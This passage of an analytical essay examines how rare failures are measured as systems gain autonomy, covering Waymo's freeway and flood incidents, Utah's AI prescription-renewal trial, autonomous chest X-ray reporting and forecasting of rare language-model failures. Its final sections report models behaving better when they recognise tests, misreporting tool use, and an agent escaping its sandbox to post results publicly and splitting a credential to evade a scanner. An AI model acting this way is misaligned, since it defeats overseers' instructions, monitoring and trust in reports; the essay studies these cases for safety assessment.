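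The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year as it added cars. The rate is the better measure, but it was falling in the same year that the cars were driving into construction zones.

### Ten thousand construction zones a day

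Waymo has also said that its cars pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. This figure is more useful than total mileage because it counts occasions on which the cars could make this mistake. But most of Waymo's driving is on streets, and the figure doesn't show how many of the zones were on freeways. Steering around a coned-off hole in a quiet street gives a car little practice for a closed freeway lane at full speed.

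The choice of denominator can change the failure rate by a factor of thousands. The table covers the roughly 100 days between the return to freeways and 5 November, and counts only the entry near Burlingame. The first row uses Waymo's figure, but the numbers of opportunities in the other rows are invented.

| What counts as an opportunity to fail | Opportunities in 100 days | Failures | Failure rate |
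|---|---|---|---|
| A car passes any construction zone | 1,000,000 | 3 | 1 in 333,000 |
| A car passes a construction zone on a freeway | 10,000 | 3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| A car passes one that closes the lane or ramp it would have used | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 330 |
| A closure of this last kind has Waymos passing it | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The third row is the most useful for a passenger because it gives the chance that their own car will drive into a closure that blocks its way. The fourth row comes closest to a construction crew's risk, since many Waymos pass while the crew works at one closure. The first row includes so many situations in which the car had almost no chance of making this mistake that it would look reassuring even if the cars failed at a large share of freeway closures.

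Waymo's approval process already allows for the right measure, the success rate per encounter, which Favarò and colleagues use as one way to assess whether a car obeys traffic rules. To settle the argument about construction zones, Waymo would have to publish that rate for freeway closures, with the number of separate closures and of cars that encountered each one. Because people drive into closed lanes too, a fair comparison also needs human drivers' success rate at the same closures.

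### When the approved conditions shrink

Waymo's cars had another rare problem that did not show up in the crash rate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The flood swept it away, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

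The company had no new software ready, so on the same day it restricted when and where the cars could drive. It used weather data and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions were meant to reduce how often the cars encountered water, but did not improve their ability to judge it.

Restricting driving is a sensible first response to a hazard that nobody can fix quickly. A restriction can take effect within hours, even if nobody has found the fault in the software. It is also easier to justify than a repair, because keeping a car out of floods requires no evidence that it can handle them.

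This kind of restriction does, however, depend on a good prediction of where the floods will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. The April restriction applied to faster roads, so it may not have covered some of these streets, or the weather controls may have missed them. Either way, Waymo had to replace the smaller exclusion with a larger one.

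Construction zones are partly predictable in the same way. Road authorities plan many closures in advance, and Waymo could keep its cars off those stretches, which seems to be part of what it tried to do after the Phoenix incidents. But a crew can close a lane at short notice after a crash, and the Highway Patrol can hold back traffic wherever there is debris. No map will show either in time. Until the cars can reliably recognise such situations, Waymo can be sure of avoiding them only by keeping the cars off freeways.

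### Whether the ban was justified

Waymo's strongest argument against the ban is that it will likely lead to more injuries. On streets, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. If the freeway ban makes Waymo's trips slower or more expensive, some passengers will go back to human-driven cars, and some of those will crash. Other trips will stay with Waymo but move from freeways to streets with intersections and pedestrians. The company can add that it recalled the cars itself and restricted freeway driving in April and May before California ordered it to. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority.

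This argument would be much stronger with a freeway crash rate, which Waymo has the mileage to calculate. Without one, the claim that freeway trips are also safer with Waymo is plausible but unproven.

The DMV's case rests on the same mistake happening again after Waymo had explained and corrected it. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating came after the update, according to The Straits Times. An assessor who follows Salako and colleagues would base confidence in the next repair on how earlier ones had turned out, and could not have high confidence after two that apparently did not work.

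The DMV seems to have the better argument about driverless cars near road crews. The average crash rate doesn't measure that risk, the cars failed under real conditions after the fix, and workers standing in a closed lane have not chosen to take part. The order is broader than the evidence in that it covers long stretches of freeway with no construction, but a narrower order would have relied on Waymo knowing where every closure was.

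Some of the evidence for a return could come from the supervised tests Waymo is still running. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 freeway closures, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 separate closures without entering any. If its test cars encountered 20 different closures each night, that would take 150 nights, provided the software stayed the same. If a test driver took over near the cones, it would be hard to tell whether the car would have entered the closure.

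Staged closures on a test track would be faster. Engineers could vary the cone spacing, signs and lighting, and drive the car toward the closures hundreds of times. The tests would have to include other traffic. In May the cars may have driven between the cones partly to avoid other hazards on the freeway, so the software might have passed every test on an empty track.

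## Medical AI: from a doctor's check to acting alone

Waymo's cars moved to new roads with the same degree of independence. A medical AI system may instead keep the same task and the same kind of patients but start working without the doctor who used to check its work. The existing record describes the system and the doctor working together, so it does not fully match the new conditions, even though the cases have not changed.

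### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend such rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with the state. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

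The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and allergy tablets to antidepressants and the blood thinner apixaban, and excludes controlled substances. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

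Doctors review less of its work as the trial proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the agreement sets a single threshold of 250 patients.

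The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required values. It also has no numerical stopping rule, although the state or the company can end the trial at any time for any reason. In April the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. Without a number, nobody outside the state government can tell how close Doctronic is to meeting that condition. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October doctors were still approving every renewal, according to a Hungarian news report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*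 (2026).

### What 250 patients can show

If doctors found no errors among the first 250 patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1.2% with 95% confidence. At 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 errors.

The two versions of the threshold would give different assurance about individual drugs. If doctors checked 250 renewals in each of the agreement's nine drug classes, they would check 2,250 in all, and the 1.2% limit would hold for each class separately. With 250 patients in total, the limit would hold only for all the drugs combined, and each of the 192 drugs would have an average of 1.3 patients. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, ten of the 250 patients would be taking them, and ten renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

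The state has since begun to treat the riskier drugs differently. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that patients on apixaban and two similar drugs answer questions about bleeding, with any worrying answer sending the case to a doctor. These patients would get only a 30-day supply at first, need current laboratory results on file, and have to see a doctor after about 90 days. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has removed two drugs from the list.

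### From 99% agreement to 91%

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care visits by phone or video, whose authors included the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in about 90 cases, the AI and the clinician agreed on the plan but not on the leading diagnosis. This suggests the plans were often too general for agreement on them to be a demanding test. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another three months.

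The first five months of the trial gave a lower figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought this unnecessary in 31% of them. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 65 renewals that the doctor questioned and passed on about 87 cases that the doctor thought it didn't need to.

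Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If it was 250 requests, which would mean 180 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could be from about 86% to 94%.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two approved 97% of all renewals, and the report attributes their disagreements to normal differences between doctors. But the second review could only raise the approval rate, because the second doctor didn't review the renewals that the first had approved. They would probably have questioned some of those too. If each renewal had needed both doctors' approval, the rate would have been at most 91%.

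### Why agreement is not safety

The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail, but the patient doesn't mention it and it isn't in the pharmacy record, the AI and the doctor will both approve a drug that may now be dangerous. If one patient in 200 had a hidden problem like this, the doctors could agree with every recommendation while 0.5% of the renewals were unsafe.

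In its May memorandum, the state lists what a pharmacy record may lack, including recent blood tests, blood pressure, a new pregnancy and notes from a hospital stay. It argues that many ordinary renewals rely on equally little information. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records, and clinics often approve requests in bulk with little individual review. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so requiring full medical records would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video consultation, but let them decline both.

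This argument is reasonable on access but weaker on safety. The memorandum claims that the drug list leaves out the medicines that most require a full record, yet it also names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also acknowledges that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

An agreement rate also doesn't measure how much harm a disagreement does, because it gives a needless delay in a heart drug the same weight as one in an allergy tablet. At about three months, Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Refusals can do harm too. The May memorandum cites an estimate that about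 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

To measure safety, the state would have to follow what happens to patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient with internal bleeding goes to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The state could check hospital admissions 30 and 90 days after each renewal and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The state plans to take most of its measurements of benefit in the later phases, so it will have to decide whether to let the AI act before a doctor's check without yet knowing how much patients gain.

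The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement too late, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused, saying that a doctor reviewed every renewal. That answered the immediate concern, because doctors reviewed each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In phase two, doctors will still review every renewal, but only after the AI has issued it.

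### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. It leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit has European certification for this use. Its *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes the three stages in which the company introduces the software.

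The first stage is an audit of past images. The software reads X-rays that the hospital's radiologists have already reported on, often from a couple of years of the hospital's records, to estimate what share it could safely handle. It then drafts reports on new patients while staff at the hospital and Oxipit monitor the drafts. In the last stage, it issues reports on high-confidence normal X-rays without a radiologist.

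*AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) describes an independent test of ChestLink by Louis Plesner's group at the University of Copenhagen, using X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists decided whether each image was normal, and a third settled disagreements. None of them knew the software's conclusions. They classified 429 X-rays as normal, and ChestLink identified 120 of these as normal with high confidence. That is 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of all X-rays, as AuntMinnie's version of the report notes.

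A Finnish study gives a better idea of the errors. By Oxipit's summary, it covered 9,579 past X-rays from primary care, and a panel of readers agreed that 4,644 were normal. ChestLink cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays and correctly withheld 99.8% of the abnormal ones. These rounded figures imply that it would have issued reports on about 1,700 X-rays, or 18% of the total, and that about ten of those reports, or roughly 0.6%, would have missed an abnormality. The 99.8% sounds much better because the same ten errors are divided by all 4,935 abnormal X-rays, most of which a radiologist would have read anyway.

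The error rate per report also depends on the share of X-rays that are abnormal. If ChestLink performed equally well in a ward where nine out of ten X-rays were abnormal, it would miss 18 abnormalities in 10,000 X-rays and correctly clear 364, so nearly 5% of its reports would be wrong. A hospital therefore needs its own audit of past images, with separate results for wards and clinics that see different patients.

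The Finnish study also shows that a single radiologist's report is an unreliable standard. Radiologists originally reported 4,451 X-rays as normal, so the panel must have reclassified at least 193 X-rays, about 20 times the number of abnormalities that the software missed. An audit that compared ChestLink only with the original reports could easily mistake a radiologist's error for the software's, or the reverse.

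More recent evidence comes from Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, says that in tests on about 20,000 X-rays the software could report 15–20% of them as normal while holding back 99.9% of the abnormal ones from automatic reporting. If 12,000 of the X-rays were abnormal, ChestLink would have missed about 12 in some 3,500 reports, or one in 290. These are the company's own figures, and they combine prospective tests on new patients with tests on old images. In a later study of automatic reporting by Plesner's group, the software could have handled more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists now make. Plesner still said in RSNA's press release that hospitals should try the method prospectively before using it widely.

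### When the reviewer leaves

Suppose a program issues 100,000 reports a year, of which 0.5% are wrong, and a radiologist who checks them catches 90% of the errors. Of the 500 errors, the radiologist catches 450 and 50 reach patients. If the hospital stops the checks, all 500 reach patients, ten times as many as before, even though the program's error rate has not changed.

The hospital also loses the radiologists' corrections, its best source of information about the program's errors. If it audits a random 10% of reports, and the auditor is as good as the old reviewer, it will find about 45 errors a year instead of 450. It will learn of some others when a patient falls ill or has another scan, but that may take months, and the hospital may not think to check the first X-ray.

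Plesner's comparison with radiologists doesn't remove this problem. Software alone may well make fewer serious errors than a radiologist alone, but until the last stage the hospital has had both, and the two together may be safer than either. The case for letting the software work alone has to include what the radiologists do with the time they save, such as reading urgent scans sooner.

The hospital should learn as much as it can during the supervised stage, the last time a human checks every report. If radiologists see the software's draft before they form their own view, some will accept it out of habit, and their agreement will make the software look better than it is. The hospital could hide the draft from radiologists in a random share of cases, as the Danish study did in all cases, and continue these blind readings after the software begins to report alone.

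### How many audits it takes to notice a doubling

An error rate can rise because the software or the patients change. If it doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of errors in a random audit of 2,000 cases rises from 10 to 20. If the auditors raise an alarm at 16 or more errors, they have about a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 0.5%, and an 84% chance of catching the increase when it has doubled.

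Phase three of the Doctronic trial would take a long time to reach 2,000 audits. At an invented volume of 1,000 renewals a month, a 10% audit would cover 100 a month and take 20 months. If the AI's error rate had doubled, it would have made 200 errors by then instead of 100. A 5% audit would take 40 months, and the AI would have made 400 errors instead of 200. The monthly results would show little, since an audit of 100 renewals has a 61% chance of finding no errors at the old rate and a 37% chance at the doubled rate. Even in phase two, if doctors reviewed one renewal for each of the 1,000 patients and raised the alarm at ten errors, they would have only a 54% chance of noticing the doubling.

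Small audits are much better at finding a large change. If the error rate jumped to 5%, a monthly audit of 100 would find at least three errors 88% of the time, compared with about 1% at the old rate.

These figures assume the auditors are always right. If they wrongly count 2% of correct decisions as errors, the rate they observe will rise only from about 2.5% to 3%, and it will take about 7,600 audits to detect the doubling as reliably. Utah's doctors questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations, and a second doctor usually disagreed with the first. So the state may gain more from having two doctors settle each suspected error than from a larger sample.

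An audit of prescription renewals could also focus more on risky drugs. A random sample includes vitamins and allergy tablets, for which an error would seldom matter. If 40 of 1,000 monthly renewals were for blood thinners, doctors auditing 10% of renewals could review all 40 and a random sample of 60 others. The random sample is still necessary because a serious problem may appear with a drug that nobody thought was risky.

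A hospital can add X-rays showing confirmed disease to the software's workload and see whether it withholds them. If it withholds all of 1,000 such X-rays, its miss rate for X-rays of that kind is probably below 0.3%. This test takes an afternoon instead of many months, but old X-rays may not resemble those of next year's patients.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) procedure for medical software updates could also prevent an old version's safety record from being used for a new one. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on plans for AI software.

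The plan lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For each one, it describes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, both individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that follows it without a new submission. The authorisation doesn't cover changes that fail their tests or aren't listed in the plan.

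A plan for X-ray software might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner. The manufacturer could commit in advance to releasing the new version only if it missed no more than three of 3,000 abnormal X-rays that were not in its training data. Three misses would put the miss rate below about 0.26% with 95% confidence.

Greater autonomy is harder to include in a plan, because the planned changes generally have to keep the device within its intended use. Software that drafts reports for a radiologist to check has a different intended use from software that issues them alone. Removing the radiologist would therefore normally require a new submission, even if the supervised version had performed well. This seems right, because the tests in a plan measure how often the software errs, and without the radiologist no one would check for those errors before a report is issued.

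A program's autonomy can still grow without a change in its intended use. The maker of a program that already reports alone could ask the FDA to approve a plan for lowering the confidence the program needs to call an X-ray normal. The program might then go from clearing a quarter of the normal X-rays to clearing half, and radiologists would see fewer of the doubtful ones. If the FDA allowed this at all, the plan should limit missed abnormalities per autonomous report. A limit on the share of all abnormal X-rays missed would not be enough, because the program could meet it while its own reports became less reliable.

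Doctronic has no comparable plan for its renewals, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't intend to intervene in the trial, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Regular updates to the AI's safety settings are expected under the Utah agreement, but it specifies no test that a new version must pass. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

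Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, has already raised one such change. He told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found it too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI passes 280 to a doctor, who considers 87 of these referrals unnecessary and 193 justified. Suppose that new settings turn 100 of the 280 referrals into renewals, regardless of whether the referral was justified. About 69 of the extra renewals would be ones that a doctor had good reason to see first, and questionable renewals would rise from 65 to 134.

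Utah's newer agreements have some stricter rules for reducing oversight. August AI, which will also renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will plan pelvic-floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human review, HealthDay reports. Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne creams and gels, has shorter stages than Doctronic's. Doctors check prescriptions for its first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Finding no errors in 100 patients shows only that the error rate is below about 3%, which is easier to accept for a cream that may irritate the skin than for a blood thinner.

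## Language models: forecasting rare failures from small tests

Doctors in Utah can check the first 250 patients' renewals one by one, but a new language model can receive more requests on its first day than its developer could ever test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical safety tests at hundreds to thousands of requests and the use of released models at billions a day.

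Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. The chance of at least one such answer in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a task of n steps. In a test of 10,000 requests the chance is 1%, so the model will almost certainly pass. In 10 million requests it is 99.995%, and we would expect about ten dangerous answers. By the rule of three, passing the test shows only that the rate is below three in 10,000, which would allow 3,000 dangerous answers in 10 million requests. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

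### Measuring how close each request came

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a request produces the harmful output the request's *elicitation probability*. A single trial will usually produce no harmful output whether that chance is one in 1,000 or one in a billion, even though the first request is far more dangerous.

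A tester can estimate this probability by asking for many answers to the same request and counting the harmful ones. The tester can instead calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its words. This takes much less computation and works even when the probability is too small to estimate by counting.

The requests with the highest probabilities usually account for most of the risk. To predict how high they will go, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

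ψ = −log(−log p).

They assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of many random values tends towards under fairly general conditions. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, its logarithm then falls along a straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one request in n exceeds, Q(n), satisfies log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, so

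Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

(The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed.) The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

In practice, if we write the highest expected probability as 10^(−d), every tenfold increase in requests multiplies d by the same factor. In this invented example, the line through the test results has a = −8.0 and b = −27.9, and the factor is 0.75:

| Number of requests | d | Highest expected probability of a harmful answer |
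|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (the whole test) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points it uses. If the value for 1,000 requests were one in 3 million instead of one in 1 million, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from one in 2,400 to about one in 20,000.

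### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to give a specific harmful answer. Using 100 to 1,000 of these requests, they forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

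They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and forecast how often some prompt would lead it to choose the misaligned answer. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 10× means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

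| Forecast | Typical error, tail fit | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful answer | 50× | 250× |
| Share of requests likely to produce a key word of that answer | 6× | 4,500× |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20× | 300× |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11× | 12,500× |

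The tail fit is clearly better, but its typical error of 50× is large. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the typical error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but small probabilities matter when a model answers millions of requests. The tail fit's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

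A smaller experiment more closely resembled a real release decision. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted the answers that contained a key piece of harmful information. In some cases, no test request produced such answers more than half the time, but at least one request in the larger set did. The forecast predicted that there would be such a request in 75% of these cases.

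### What the forecast assumes

In all these experiments, the test requests and the later requests came from the same source and differed only in number. Real users may ask about things the tester never thought of. Suppose one request in 50,000 is in a rare dialect, and the model gives a harmful answer to half of these. A test of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including one. Across 10 million uses, there would be about 200 such requests and 100 harmful answers. The ten highest scores in the test would probably all come from ordinary requests and so give no sign of these harmful answers.

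The tail also has to keep its shape over the whole forecast. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability from 100 requests to at most 90,000, a factor of 900. They forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer for up to 500,000 requests, but drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a factor of a million. They think their method could extend to such volumes with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But Butler and Finelli's debugging data also lay close to a straight line on such a plot, and nobody had reason to trust that line far beyond the last point.

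Attackers can also adapt. In the invented example, one of the million requests works once in 340 tries. Someone who finds it can send it 1,000 times, with a 95% chance of at least one success, or share it with others. The forecast treats requests as independent draws, so it would greatly underestimate the number of harmful answers once people begin to copy requests that work.

An update to the model can change every elicitation probability. This is less of a problem than for driverless cars, because a developer can rerun the same requests on the new version in hours, while a car company would have to drive its test miles again.

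### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can take test requests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers published work on such "production evaluations" in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecasts made this way with failure rates after release.

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader, itself a language model, labels the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of replies with each label is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real replies for comparison. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, but left out business customers,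 the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files. The tests therefore covered a narrower range of uses than OpenAI released the models for.

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

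| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

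Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It was forecast to become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast was 170 cases per 10 million replies and the actual rate was 3,520, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations and compared the resulting failure rates with its real ones, so neither the model nor the mix of conversations could explain the gap. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5× without these differences.

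Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones for a release decision, and a median error does not show the direction of these misses.

OpenAI's older method uses prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In the GPT-5.4 system card, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between versions, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the older prompts did so in seven.

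Replay compares less favourably with the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better than that of assuming no change (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that replay won in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But assuming no change is bound to do badly in those cases, and a developer can't identify them before release. Replay is still useful for spotting a possible large change, as it did for invented tool results, but the evidence doesn't show that it forecasts better overall.

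The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results. Neither set was more accurate than the previous model's rates by a statistically significant margin.

Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for the oversampling. A developer could also fit a tail to elicitation probabilities measured on real conversations, which would reduce the doubt about where the test requests came from.

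Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders can therefore use old public conversations to roughly check a developer's claims about ordinary chat.

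### When models recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests it takes to be real and once in 100,000 it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test requests, testers will measure about two failures per 100,000. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, users will see about 95 per 100,000. By sending more test requests, testers would only measure the wrong rate more precisely, and a tail fitted to the results would have the same bias.

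Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of traditional tests. They seemed to recognise the traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In 27% of one group of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment. It did so in fewer than one in 5,000 real or replayed conversations.

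This is strong evidence that replayed chats look more like real use. It doesn't show how much GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when it recognised a test. The last measure also depends on the model writing down what it has noticed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3, an earlier model, mentioned being tested in 2% of alignment tests early in training and 20.6% later, before any safety training. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some alignment training then at least doubled the rate. In one test, reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 55% to 3% of samples after further training, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped this reasoning or only stopped writing it down.

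### A reply and a task are different units

Most of these forecasts are for single replies. A model that works as an agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. At ten failures per 100,000 steps, a task of 300 independent steps would fail 3% of the time. But an agent that meets an obstacle may keep trying until it gets past, so the steps are not independent and the true failure rate can be much higher.

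OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During an internal test, the company told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. In another task, the model split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Each step could have passed if checked separately.

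Sheahan and Carroll's results also suggest that chats are poor evidence about agents. The WildChat forecasts had errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks as for the other behaviours. An assessor should therefore forecast failures per task and keep separate records for short and long tasks.

Replaying an agent's task is harder than replaying a chat, because the new model may try to change files or contact live systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original task and a copy of the code. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 had to choose which of two versions of a task was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better detector might still find differences.

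OpenAI has continued to use replay. It replayed GPT-5.4 conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, according to the GPT-5.5 system card. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This helps compare the two models on work by OpenAI's staff, but outside customers may give them different tasks.

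### Correcting a forecast and deciding when to stop

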